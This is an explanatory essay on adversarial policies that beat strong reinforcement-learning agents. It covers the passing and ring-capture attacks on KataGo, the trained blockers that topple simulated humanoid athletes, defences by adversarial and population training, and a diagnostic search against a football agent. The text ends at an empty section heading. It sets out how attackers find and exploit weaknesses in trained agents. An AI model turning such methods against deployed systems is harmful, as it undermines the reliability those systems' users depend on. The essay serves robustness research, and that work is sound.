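# What simple adversaries that beat strong game-playing agents show about those agents' competence and goals

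## The question, and how Go programs and self-play agents work

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a score, called a reward, for the outcome. An algorithm then adjusts the program to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Games suit this method because a win or a loss supplies the score. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human. An *adversarial policy* is a strategy that an attacker trains solely to beat one such program with legal moves. Some of these strategies have beaten very strong programs despite playing badly by usual standards.

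The clearest case is KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu first published in 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, which plays far above the best professional when it has time to search. Those opponents won nearly all their games against it. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, then beat the same opponents.

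The puzzle bears on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a strong Go program has learned the general concept of a group of stones that can or cannot be saved. It might instead have *shallow competence*, meaning that it succeeds by using patterns that are reliable in ordinary play but lacks the concept it would need to handle unusual positions. The second is whether the program has a *unified objective*, meaning that one aim, here winning the game, explains its choices across situations better than a set of separate habits does.

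An agent can pursue a goal consistently and still perform badly. Suppose a driver heads for the airport with a map that shows a bridge the river has since washed away. She ends up at the water's edge, so her route was bad, but every turn makes sense given her destination and her map. An agent could also, at least in principle, play soundly in every position anyone tries by relying on a large stock of well-drilled habits with no common aim behind them. A loss to a weak opponent is therefore direct evidence about competence, but it is evidence about aims only after someone has checked whether the losing moves make sense as attempts to win, given how the program misjudged the position.

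### The Go that the attacks depend on

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a connected group. An empty point next to a group is a *liberty*. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move.

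A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. In the KataGo experiments, each side then scored the points its stones occupied plus the empty points that only its stones enclosed, and White received 6.5 extra points for moving second. People usually stop earlier and agree which stones are doomed. The automatic scoring in these experiments removed doomed stones only in certain clear-cut cases. Otherwise, any stone left on the board counted for its owner and could stop the opponent from scoring the empty points around it. One of the attacks relies on this difference.

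A group can become permanently safe by enclosing empty spaces called *eyes*. An opponent's stone played into a one-point eye normally has no liberties and achieves nothing, unless the eye is the group's last liberty, in which case the stone captures the group. The opponent can therefore capture a group with one eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing in the eye. A group with two separate eyes is *alive*, meaning that no attack can capture it against correct defence, because the opponent can never fill both eyes at once. A *dead* group is one that no defence can save, even though its stones may stay on the board for another hundred moves. Many groups in a real game are neither alive nor dead, and their fate depends on who plays there first.

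*Ko* is a position in which the two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. The rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier position, so a player who wants to recapture must first play elsewhere, usually with a threat that demands an answer. Ko fights make a local struggle longer and harder to calculate. *Handicap stones* are stones that the weaker player receives on the board before the game begins. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional who received nine would win almost every game against any opponent, human or machine.

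When two neighbouring groups have each cut the other off and neither can make two eyes, one has to capture the other to survive. This is a *capturing race*, and in simple cases you can tell who will win by counting liberties. Suppose each group has three liberties, the groups share none of them, and it is Black's turn.

| Move | White group's liberties | Black group's liberties |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
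| Black fills one | 2 | 3 |
| White fills one | 2 | 2 |
| Black fills one | 1 | 2 |
| White fills one | 1 | 1 |
| Black fills the last | 0 (captured) | 1 |

If White has a fourth liberty and nothing else changes, each group still has one liberty left after five moves, but it is White's turn, so White captures Black's stones. The extra liberty reverses the result. Good players rarely play such races out. They count to see who wins, then play elsewhere until the count is so close that they must defend. A player who miscounts, or doesn't notice the race, plays elsewhere for one move too many.

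Most groups in Go branch like a tree, but a *cyclic group* joins up with itself to form a closed ring. Making one on purpose takes some cooperation from the opponent. The attacker places a small group that looks unable to live in an area where the victim is strong. The victim surrounds it, which is usually good play because doomed stones in an enclosure are worth points. If the surrounding stones connect all the way round, they form the ring. The attacker then builds a second wall outside the ring and "re-encircles" the victim's group, in the words of the summary on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

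The ring now has enemy stones both inside and outside it. It survives if it makes two eyes, captures some of the stones around or within it, or connects to friendly stones elsewhere. Otherwise it is in a capturing race, and possibly a losing one. Rings tend to be large, and each captured stone takes a point from its owner and gives one to the opponent, so losing a ring of forty stones swings the score by about eighty points. The attacker still has to hold enough of the rest of the board for that swing to decide the game.

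### How an AlphaZero-style program learns and chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described. At its centre is one neural network with two outputs. Given a position $s$, the *policy head* gives a probability for each possible next move, and the *value head* gives a number for how the game will probably end. (AlphaZero's value head estimates the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. KataGo's estimates the chance of winning.)

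The program can play the move its policy head rates highest, but it usually looks ahead first, using Monte Carlo *tree search*. The search starts at the current position and follows a sequence of possible moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds it to the tree and uses the value to update the running average for every position on the path that led there. The search then starts again from the current position. The number of positions examined for each move is the number of *visits*, and more visits mean stronger play.

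What steers the walk is a trade-off between moves that have looked good so far and moves that the search has barely tried. At the searching player's own turns, in the version that Wang and colleagues set out, the walk takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \, P(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

$\bar V(c)$ is the average value of everything examined after $c$, and $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for $c$. $N$ is the number of positions in the tree from the current position onward, and $n(c)$ is the number from $c$ onward. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the walk takes the move for which the average value minus the same bonus is lowest. Once the visits run out, the program picks a move with probability proportional to $n(c)^{1/\tau}$. When the "temperature" $\tau$ is small, this is nearly always the most visited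 move.

The formula shows how much the search depends on the network. Take $\alpha = 1$ and a position with two candidate moves, using invented numbers. The policy head gives move A a probability of 0.999, and A's average value stays at 0.90. Move B is the only move that saves the game, but the policy head gives it a probability of 0.001, and it has a provisional value of 0.85 until the search tries it. After 100 visits to A, A scores about 1.00 and B scores 0.86, so the search keeps choosing A. B gets its first visit only after roughly 4,300 visits to A, and that visit returns only the value head's estimate of the position after B. If the value head makes the same mistake about the board as the policy head, the search has to continue until it reaches positions where the danger is obvious.

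The network learns from *self-play*, that is, from games against current or past copies of itself. AlphaZero starts with random weights and the rules, and nothing else. Tree search chooses the moves for both sides. At the end the rules give a result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. For each position in the game, training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

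The first term trains the value head's estimate $v$ to match the actual result. The second trains the policy head's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ to match $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the distribution of moves produced by the search, and the last penalizes large weights. Search usually plays better than the raw policy head, so copying the search improves the policy head, which then guides the next round of search better.

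AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. After eight hours of training, the Go version had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. The fully trained version won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero, its immediate predecessor, that had trained for three days. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still credits AlphaZero's strength entirely to self-play.

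The only outside signal in the training loss is the result of the game, so no term rewards saving stones or winning by a larger margin. KataGo is also trained to predict other things, such as which player will own each point, but Wang and colleagues describe these outputs as training aids that have no part in choosing moves. A self-play agent learns only from games between near-equal versions of itself, so it gets little practice in types of position that neither side steers towards.

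Wang and colleagues put the KataGo network at the level of a weak professional with no search, and at superhuman level beyond 128 rounds of search per move. At 512 rounds, they estimate an Elo rating (a scale on which a gap in points predicts how often one player beats another) of about 4500, when the world's top-ranked human stood at 3845. They got these figures by chaining together matches between programs, which assumes that strength is transitive, so that whoever beats a stronger player will beat a weaker one. That assumption is fair for ordinary opponents, but the adversaries violate it, so the ratings are best read as strength against players who are trying to play good Go.

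### Simulated athletes, which act without search

The other main victims are simulated robots, which choose their actions quite differently from Go programs. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained them in the physics simulator MuJoCo to play one-on-one games such as sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. The humanoid robot has 17 powered joints. For some games its policy network has two layers of 128 units, and for others it is a recurrent network (one with a short memory) of similar size. Both are tiny compared with a Go program's network. The policy network takes joint angles, speeds, contact forces and the opponent's position as input and outputs the next movement directly.

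These agents also learned by self-play, using Proximal Policy Optimization, a method that makes actions more likely when they turned out better than expected and limits how far the policy can shift in one update. When Bansal and colleagues paired each agent with the newest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never caught up, so they drew opponents at random from older versions. A win earned +1000 and a loss −1000. Before that reward took over, the agents spent roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training earning points for simpler things, such as standing up and moving towards the goal.

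A separate value network helped during training, but the agent doesn't look ahead when it plays. The policy network's output directly moves the body, so a bad output makes the agent stumble. A failure here shows a flaw in the policy network alone. When a Go program fails despite thousands of search visits per move, its policy and value heads have gone wrong and the search has failed to correct them, which is more surprising.

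### Adversaries, and the test that separates an exploit from stronger play

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea with these athletes as targets. The *victim* is the trained agent under attack, and its weights stay fixed. The *adversary* is an opponent that learns only to beat that victim. It can affect what the victim observes only by how it plays, not by tampering with the victim's inputs.

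Fixing the victim changes the learning problem. In a two-player game each side's best strategy depends on what the other side is learning. With a frozen victim, its responses become part of the environment, much like gravity or friction. In the notation of Gleave and colleagues, if $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ gives the next state after the adversary's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$, the adversary faces

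$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's unchanging policy. That is an ordinary single-player problem, and standard reinforcement learning applies. The assumption favours the attacker, since a human who kept losing the same way would adapt. Gleave and colleagues defend it on the ground that developers of safety-critical systems commonly test a model and then freeze it. Their attacker could see only the victim's actions. The Go attackers had more: they could run the victim's network on any position they liked, though they could not read its weights.

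*Exploitability* is how much more the best possible opponent would score against an agent than against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win might score +1 and a loss −1. Perfect play chooses the three moves equally often and breaks even on average. Against someone who always plays rock, the best reply is always paper, so the exploitability is 1. If someone plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25.

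Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute the best reply to KataGo, but a trained adversary gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Two perfect players who alternate colours would split their games evenly, so if an adversary wins 90 per cent of such games against KataGo, KataGo's exploitability is at least 40 percentage points. A failed attack proves rather little, because it gives no upper bound. No program plays Go perfectly, so some exploitability is expected. The important questions are how large it is and how little skill an attacker needs to win.

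*Non-transitivity* is a circle of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Games of skill mostly don't seem to work this way. According to Wang and colleagues, Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games like Go become more transitive as players improve. On that view, such circles should be least likely among the strongest Go players.

Beating KataGo is not, by itself, evidence of a weakness, because a program with longer training or deeper search might win by being better at Go. Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call such a win an attack, even if a cleverer method achieved it with little compute. They therefore tracked the adversary's training and thinking time, and looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. If general strength decided all three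 matches, the first two results would mean the adversary was far stronger than the ordinary player. Since the ordinary player wins anyway, the victim's loss must be due to something particular to its pairing with the adversary.

The adversary's results against other opponents show that it is a weak player, rather than a strong one with an odd weakness that one amateur happened to hit. The circle of three results alone fits either reading. The novice on the research team beat the ring-making adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and overwhelmingly beat a second adversary, which relied on passing. Wang and colleagues also put the ring-making adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Kyu grades count down towards 1 as players improve, and the dan grades of strong amateurs lie beyond that.

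One weakness in this evidence is that the adversary used KataGo's network to predict replies even when it played people. Its human opponents had no particular reason to make the moves it planned for. A version with an accurate model of human play might have done better. Wang and colleagues conjecture that it would not have won significantly more games, since their adversaries transferred poorly even from one KataGo network to another, but they did not build one to test this.

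## Experiments with simulated humanoid athletes

For their victims, Gleave and colleagues used simulated athletes whose weights Bansal and colleagues had published. Each athlete had trained through self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. (In one step the robot reads its sensors and moves its joints once.) Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against each victim for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many, with the same algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization.

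Because the victim's policy was fixed, the adversary faced an ordinary single-player learning problem. It received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, and earned nothing for standing up, blocking or touching its opponent. Training one adversary took little compute, about eight hours on four processor cores.

For each victim, they trained five adversaries from different random starting weights, kept the best one and counted its wins over 1,000 episodes. They compared it with the policies that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play (the "normal" opponents), a robot that moves its joints at random, and a limp robot that applies no force.

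### Results in each game

The clearest result comes from You Shall Not Pass, a game in which a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary played the blocker and stopped the runner in 86 per cent of episodes, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, the adversary also stayed on the ground and did better than the normal opponents.

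The way Bansal and colleagues scored these games helps to explain why the victims had so little practice against such behaviour. A blocker that kept the runner out earned +1000 if it was still standing at the end, but 0 if it was not. A successful goalkeeper earned an extra 500 for staying upright. The victims' training opponents therefore had good reason to stand. The runner, however, lost 1000 points whenever it failed to get past, whether or not the blocker was standing, so it had just as much reason to get past a blocker on the floor.

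Lying down does not work in Sumo Humans, because a wrestler that falls loses at once. The adversary instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of bouts while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of bouts against the other two victims, which is worse than normal opponents did. Bansal and colleagues had called a bout a tie if a wrestler fell before anyone touched it, whereas Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss for that wrestler. The change matters less than it might seem, because in training a tie had carried the same 1000-point penalty for both wrestlers as a defeat.

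The attack worked better against some victims than others. Its most dramatic results come from You Shall Not Pass, which had only one published victim, and the sumo results show that victims trained the same way can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to the same trick.

### Strangeness alone is usually not enough

The random and limp robots test whether the victims lost simply because a neural network does badly on any input unlike its training data. Neither robot behaves like a trained athlete, yet they won less than 1 per cent of episodes in You Shall Not Pass. The runner failed only against the particular movements that the adversary's training had discovered.

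The two comparison robots are less informative in the other games. They also won less than 1 per cent of sumo bouts, but Bansal and colleagues note that a humanoid acting at random cannot stand and loses within a few steps, so the victim is barely tested before the bout ends. In Kick and Defend they won 30 to 50 per cent of episodes. The kicker evidently misses often even without a competent defender, so anyone reading the adversary's results in that game should first subtract those misses.

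### The masking test

The adversary might still have won by physical means, for instance by lying where the runner had to step. Gleave and colleagues ruled this out in You Shall Not Pass by testing a "masked" runner. They kept the runner's weights the same but replaced its information about the opponent's position with a constant value for a typical starting position. The runner still received live information about its own body. They then ran it against the normal blocker and against the adversary, which they did not retrain.

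If the adversary's body was an obstacle, masking should have made things worse, since the runner could no longer steer around it. If the adversary worked through the runner's observations, masking should have cured the problem. These are the blocker's win rates:

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

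The top row shows that the runner normally benefits from observing its opponent and does worse without that information. Against the adversary, it does much worse with that information than without it. The effect was similar but weaker in the other games. More information would never harm an ideal reasoner, because it could ignore any observation that did not help. The runner could not do this, because its network turned the opponent's posture into movements of its own legs, and for some postures those movements made it fall.

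The table also shows a kind of non-transitivity. The normal runner does better than the other runner against a normal blocker but far worse against the adversary, so no single ranking of the runners by strength fits both rows.

The runner's 99 per cent win rate when masked shows that it can run. An earlier experiment suggests that the sumo wrestlers could also balance. Bansal and colleagues put a trained wrestler alone in a simulated wind, with zeros in the part of its input that normally described the opponent. In the gentlest wind it stayed up for 372 steps on average, against 179 for a robot trained only to walk. In the strongest it lasted 123 steps against 95, though individual trials varied widely. In both cases the agents kept their basic motor skills when an opponent's movements could not interfere, so the flaw lay in how their policies responded to an opponent.

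### Inside the network, and in different bodies

Gleave and colleagues also studied the victims' activations, the outputs of individual units in the policy network. They recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 steps against one normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model of which combinations were usual. This let them measure how likely the victims' activations against other opponents were under that model.

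The victim's activations were least likely when it played the adversary. This fits the idea that the adversary pushes the victim's network into unfamiliar states, but it doesn't explain the victim's collapse, because activations against the random robot were almost as unlikely and the random robot hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random robot did. A second analysis mapped the activations in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. On the map for one of the kickers, the activations were most scattered against the adversary, less scattered against the random robot, and least scattered against a normal opponent. The adversary may be driving the network through many unusual states in quick succession rather than into one, but that still doesn't explain why the victim falls.

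The adversary's success may also depend on how much of the victim's input it controls. When both wrestlers were humanoids, 24 of the numbers the victim received were its opponent's joint positions. When both were four-legged robots called Ants, only 15 were, and the adversary won far less often. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because image classifiers are also easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. But an Ant may be harder to attack simply because it has four legs to stand on and is harder to topple. Bansal and colleagues remark that even an Ant acting at random is a good opponent in a small ring.

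In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) later found a cleaner comparison in a much simpler game, Simple Push. Two players move on a plane with two landmarks, and only the defender knows which landmark is the real target. The usual attack failed in this game. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send the other a meaningless token at every step, with no effect on movement or scoring. A perfect player would ignore the tokens. Adversaries began to beat their victims when the vocabulary had 50 or more tokens, but not when it had fewer than 25.

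The bodies and the rules stayed the same here, so this is better evidence that extra input gives an attacker more to exploit. It isn't decisive, because training also became less stable as the vocabulary grew, and the larger channel may have produced victims that played worse. Czempin and Gleave also found adversaries in Laser Tag, a game on a flat grid whose inputs are much smaller than a humanoid's, so simple games aren't always safe.

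### Tied to familiar opponents

Self-play can fail to prevent this kind of defeat because a player's training opponents, although they are all trying to beat it, come from a narrow range. Two players can settle into a local equilibrium, in which no small change of strategy would help either of them, even though a very different strategy would easily beat one of them. An adversary that starts from random weights isn't confined to strategies similar to those the victim and its training partner settled on.

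Bansal and colleagues had already seen a milder version of the problem. After very long training, their agents became good against particular kinds of opponent and did worse against others, including opponents trained from different random weights. Training three policies together, with each one's opponents drawn from the whole pool, produced a humanoid wrestler that clearly beat the best one trained alone, but it made little difference for Ants.

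In the published version of their paper, Gleave and colleagues dispute that the victims were simply too closely fitted to their training partners, pointing out that the victims beat a range of opponents. This does rule out the crudest form of overfitting, in which a policy can cope with only one partner. But most of those opponents were athletes produced by the same recipe, under scoring rules that favoured staying upright. The victims could be competent against all of them and still have no sensible response to an opponent that does something no such athlete would do.

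### Training the victims to resist

If unfamiliar opponents are the problem, training the victim against the adversary (adversarial training) seems like the natural remedy. Gleave and colleagues tried this on the runner in You Shall Not Pass. They trained one version only against the adversary and another against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each episode.

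Both versions learned to beat the original adversary, whose win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10. (The starting rates in this experiment were 87 and 48 per cent, a point higher than the figures above.) The version that had practised only against the adversary no longer played well against a normal blocker. The version with mixed practice kept most of its skill, but the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 48 to 57 per cent. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that help against ordinary opponents but that an adversary can easily manipulate. If so, a runner that stopped using those cues would do worse against ordinary opponents.

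More seriously, when the researchers froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack, new adversaries beat these runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, which had never been trained to resist such attacks.

The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign of progress, since the retrained runner no longer seems to fall from confusion and the attacker has to physically obstruct it. They have a point, because tripping an opponent is a recognisable way to stop it. But the win rates did not improve, and we can't tell from a single round of retraining whether more rounds would have left the attacker with no way to win.

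In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained a separate network to imitate the victim and used its predictions to guide the adversary. On the same four games, their adversaries avoided defeat significantly more often than those from earlier methods. They also report more encouraging results from retraining, with victims retrained against these stronger adversaries becoming substantially more resilient to adversaries from several algorithms. A harder test is to train a new adversary against the retrained victim, because the earlier repair failed that test.

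### More opponents from the start

Gleave and colleagues had proposed training victims against a large and varied population of opponents. Czempin and Gleave tested a version of this, though in Laser Tag and Simple Push rather than with humanoids. Their victim trained against $n$ opponents at once, which had the same network architecture and objective and differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent received as much training as the victim, so the total amount of training was $n+1$ times the victim's own.

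The measure of robustness was how long a new adversary had to train before it came out ahead. In Laser Tag, victims trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average, although some victims proved hard to attack. An adversary needed almost twice as long against a victim that had trained with 80 opponents. That is a modest improvement for roughly 80 times the computation, and each further increase in the population helped less. Adversaries that kept training, for up to 50 million steps, eventually beat these victims on average.

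Adversaries trained against the undefended self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps, so by the end of the experiment those victims looked more robust than the defended ones. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the adversaries' training was unstable. If so, the undefended victims looked more robust only because the adversaries attacking them had learned badly.

Training against a population worked better in Simple Push and required far fewer opponents. Two opponents made the victim significantly harder to beat, and sixteen worked no better. An adversary had to train for at least as long as the victim to get ahead, and even with twice the training its advantage was small. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broadly different strategies a game allows, and Simple Push allows only a handful. If they are right, the method will probably work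 poorly in games with many possible strategies, where an attacker needs only one that the population missed.

### Searching for situations instead of opponents

An adversary usually finds one way to win and repeats it, which gives little idea of how many other weaknesses the victim has. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) instead search for starting positions from which a strong agent does worse than a weaker one would. Their method, called MADRID, does not train an opponent.

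The target was TiZero, a system that controls ten players in a simulated eleven-a-side football match (the game's software runs the goalkeeper). TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and was the strongest system of its kind. For comparison, the search used 51 weaker policies, consisting of 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots included with the game.

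MADRID begins with random arrangements of the players and the ball. It repeatedly picks one, nudges everyone's position slightly, and plays out the opening 128 steps. (A full match has 3,000.) A goal for a team counts +1, a goal against it −1, and no goal 0. If $V(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is the average result for policy $A$ against policy $B$, the score of a position is

$$V(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

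where $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $\pi_R$ is the weaker policy. Both terms use TiZero as the opponent, so the score compares how well the two policies do when they take over the same team in the same position. If the weaker policy always scores and TiZero never manages a goal from there, for example, the score is 1. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and keeps the highest-scoring position in each cell for each weaker policy. This forces the search to spread out instead of finding the same mistake again and again.

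TiZero did better than the weaker policies on purely random positions. In about 90 per cent of the positions that the search kept, a weaker policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70 per cent of the trials it scored within the 128 steps. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the game involves a lot of chance, each score was an average of only four attempts, and a search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will keep some lucky ones. The positions are also artificial, and some might never come up in a real match.

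The individual mistakes are harder to attribute to luck. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, in situations where the weaker policy kept the ball, ran on and scored. Its players shot into their own goal from some positions. They also sprinted at all times and tended to block opponents rather than tackle them, so an attacker who walked with the ball could get past three defenders and score. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude from the offside passes that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. A narrower reading is that TiZero seldom met such positions in training and never had to learn what to do in them. The failures are of several kinds, and a single adversary would probably not have revealed them all.

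*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis that appeared online in December 2025, discusses this work alongside a training method that draws on the same idea. The method keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a set of environments in which the learner does badly against that opponent. It chooses the opponent and the environment together because a learner may handle each separately but fail when they are combined.

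None of these experiments compared its victims with people. TiZero's opponents were its own earlier versions and simple bots, and the humanoid athletes faced only other simulated robots. The athletes had tiny networks and did not look ahead before acting. Their defeats are good evidence that self-play can produce policies that depend on facing the sort of opponent they trained with, but they don't show whether an agent with a far larger network, superhuman strength and search would have any weakness that such a poor opponent could exploit.

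## Trained adversaries against superhuman Go programs

Unlike the simulated athletes, KataGo has a large network and uses search. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating in 2022. Some newer, larger networks may have been up to 150 Elo points stronger, but they had played too few rated games for anyone to be sure.

### How the adversary learns

The adversary's training resembles self-play, except that the opponent is always the frozen victim. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because the aim is to beat the victim, not imitate it.

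The adversary runs its own tree search before each move. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did this against KataGo would plan for replies that KataGo never makes. The adversary's search therefore samples KataGo's replies from the probabilities given by KataGo's own policy head. At the adversary's turns, the search uses the normal formula, but averages only over finished games and positions where the adversary is to move.

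Suppose the adversary is considering a plan to capture forty stones, and a single reply would save them. A normal search models a competent opponent, so it finds the reply and drops the plan. The adversary's search instead samples replies from the victim's policy head. If the policy head gives the saving reply a probability of 1 per cent, the search tries it about once in a hundred times, and the plan keeps a high value.

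That value is right for a victim that plays straight from its policy head, but the method underestimates a victim that searches, because the search may find the saving reply. Wang and colleagues also built an exact version that runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns. For an adversary making 600 visits against a victim making 4,096, this could take almost 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move. They therefore trained with the approximate version and used the exact one mainly to measure how much the approximation misses.

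The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers where the victim's has 40, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation. The adversary starts with random weights, partly because the attacker cannot read the victim's weights and so could not copy them. Wang and colleagues also wanted to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better ordinary player. But a network with random weights loses practically every game against KataGo, and if it loses every game, it cannot learn from the results which moves were better.

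KataGo's training method eases this problem a little, because the network also has to predict details such as who will own each point, and it can learn those from a lost game. A curriculum helps more. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, and the adversary trained against progressively stronger ones, moving on whenever it won more than half its games. The ring-making adversary then faced the strongest network with 2 visits per move, then 4, 8, and eventually 131,072. From 2 visits onward, it had to win 75 per cent of its games before moving up.

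### An adversary that wins by passing

The first adversary trained only against victims that played without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary's training used about 0.13 per cent as much compute.

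The adversary walls off one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo is overwhelmingly strong. A human player would call the scattered stones dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead.

The adversary won these games because of the automatic scoring, a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules. It removes doomed stones only from territory that is *pass-alive*, which roughly means that the surrounding stones would survive even if their owner passed every turn. KataGo's walls did not meet that standard, so the adversary's scattered stones stayed on the board, and each one kept the whole empty region around it from counting as KataGo's territory. The adversary's corner contained no enemy stones, so it counted in full.

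Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent, but it won only 1.2 per cent of the games. On average, the network predicted a 135-point win one move before KataGo lost by 86 points.

In the same games, the adversary's much smaller network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6 per cent, and the adversary won 98.8 per cent of the time. Networks of this kind can therefore learn to evaluate such positions, but KataGo's had not. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this is because the games look so different from those KataGo played against itself in training.

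Much cruder attacks sometimes work on a network without search. A program that played random legal moves as near the edge as possible won 45 per cent of its games as White against the same KataGo network. Most of those wins depended on White's 6.5 extra points, and the program almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to the edge-playing program and to one that chose among all legal moves at random.

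KataGo can stop the passing attack with a small amount of search. At 8 visits per move, it lost only 15 per cent of its games when the adversary used the search that takes less compute, but 88 per cent when the adversary used the exact search. Against the exact search, KataGo's losses fell to 8 per cent at 16 visits, and the adversary could not win at 32 visits or more.

### Was the passing attack a technicality?

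Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, several commenters pointed out that KataGo wins the published games under any rules that people use with each other. Two people would agree that the scattered stones were dead, or play on until it was obvious. One commenter gave KataGo's developers credit for the result, because people use KataGo as a playing partner and a program that captured every dead stone before passing would annoy them.

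Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. KataGo trains on many rule sets, and the network receives the current one as part of its input. David Wu, KataGo's creator, told them that the exact rules of the experiments made up a few per cent of the training games, or up to 10 to 20 per cent counting rule sets that differ only in ways irrelevant here. The researchers had switched off optional settings that make KataGo pass more readily against people. A commenter in the thread who had claimed that the training rules were different withdrew the claim after looking up the definition of pass-alive.

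The effect of search also counts against the objection. When the search reaches a finished game, it uses the real result under the rules in force. A few more visits changed KataGo's decision to pass, which would not have happened if it had been playing for a win under human scoring. The whole program was therefore playing under the computer rules, and its network had misjudged the position.

A stronger criticism in the thread is that the network only has to suggest moves to the search and doesn't have to play well alone. Positions where a pass throws away a won game may have been so rare in training that the network had little chance to learn about them, and any realistic amount of search makes up for this. According to second-hand reports in the thread, Wu was untroubled for much the same reasons and at first could not reproduce the failure when KataGo used any search, though Wang and colleagues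 later listed him among those who had confirmed it. The passing attack is therefore good evidence about the network without search, but almost none about KataGo as people run it.

Wang and colleagues patched the weakness by hand, allowing the program to pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The patched program won about 46 per cent of its games against the unpatched one, both without search and with 2,048 visits, so the patch weakened it only slightly. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program.

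The patch restricts KataGo's passing, which created a new weakness. In a *seki*, whichever player moves first in a standoff between two groups loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. A program that may not pass eventually has to play there. In one position the unpatched KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version broke the standoff and lost by 25.5. One of the team's later adversaries learned to set up this situation, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo. An attack on the patched program therefore reveals little about KataGo unless it also works on the original.

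### Learning to capture a ring

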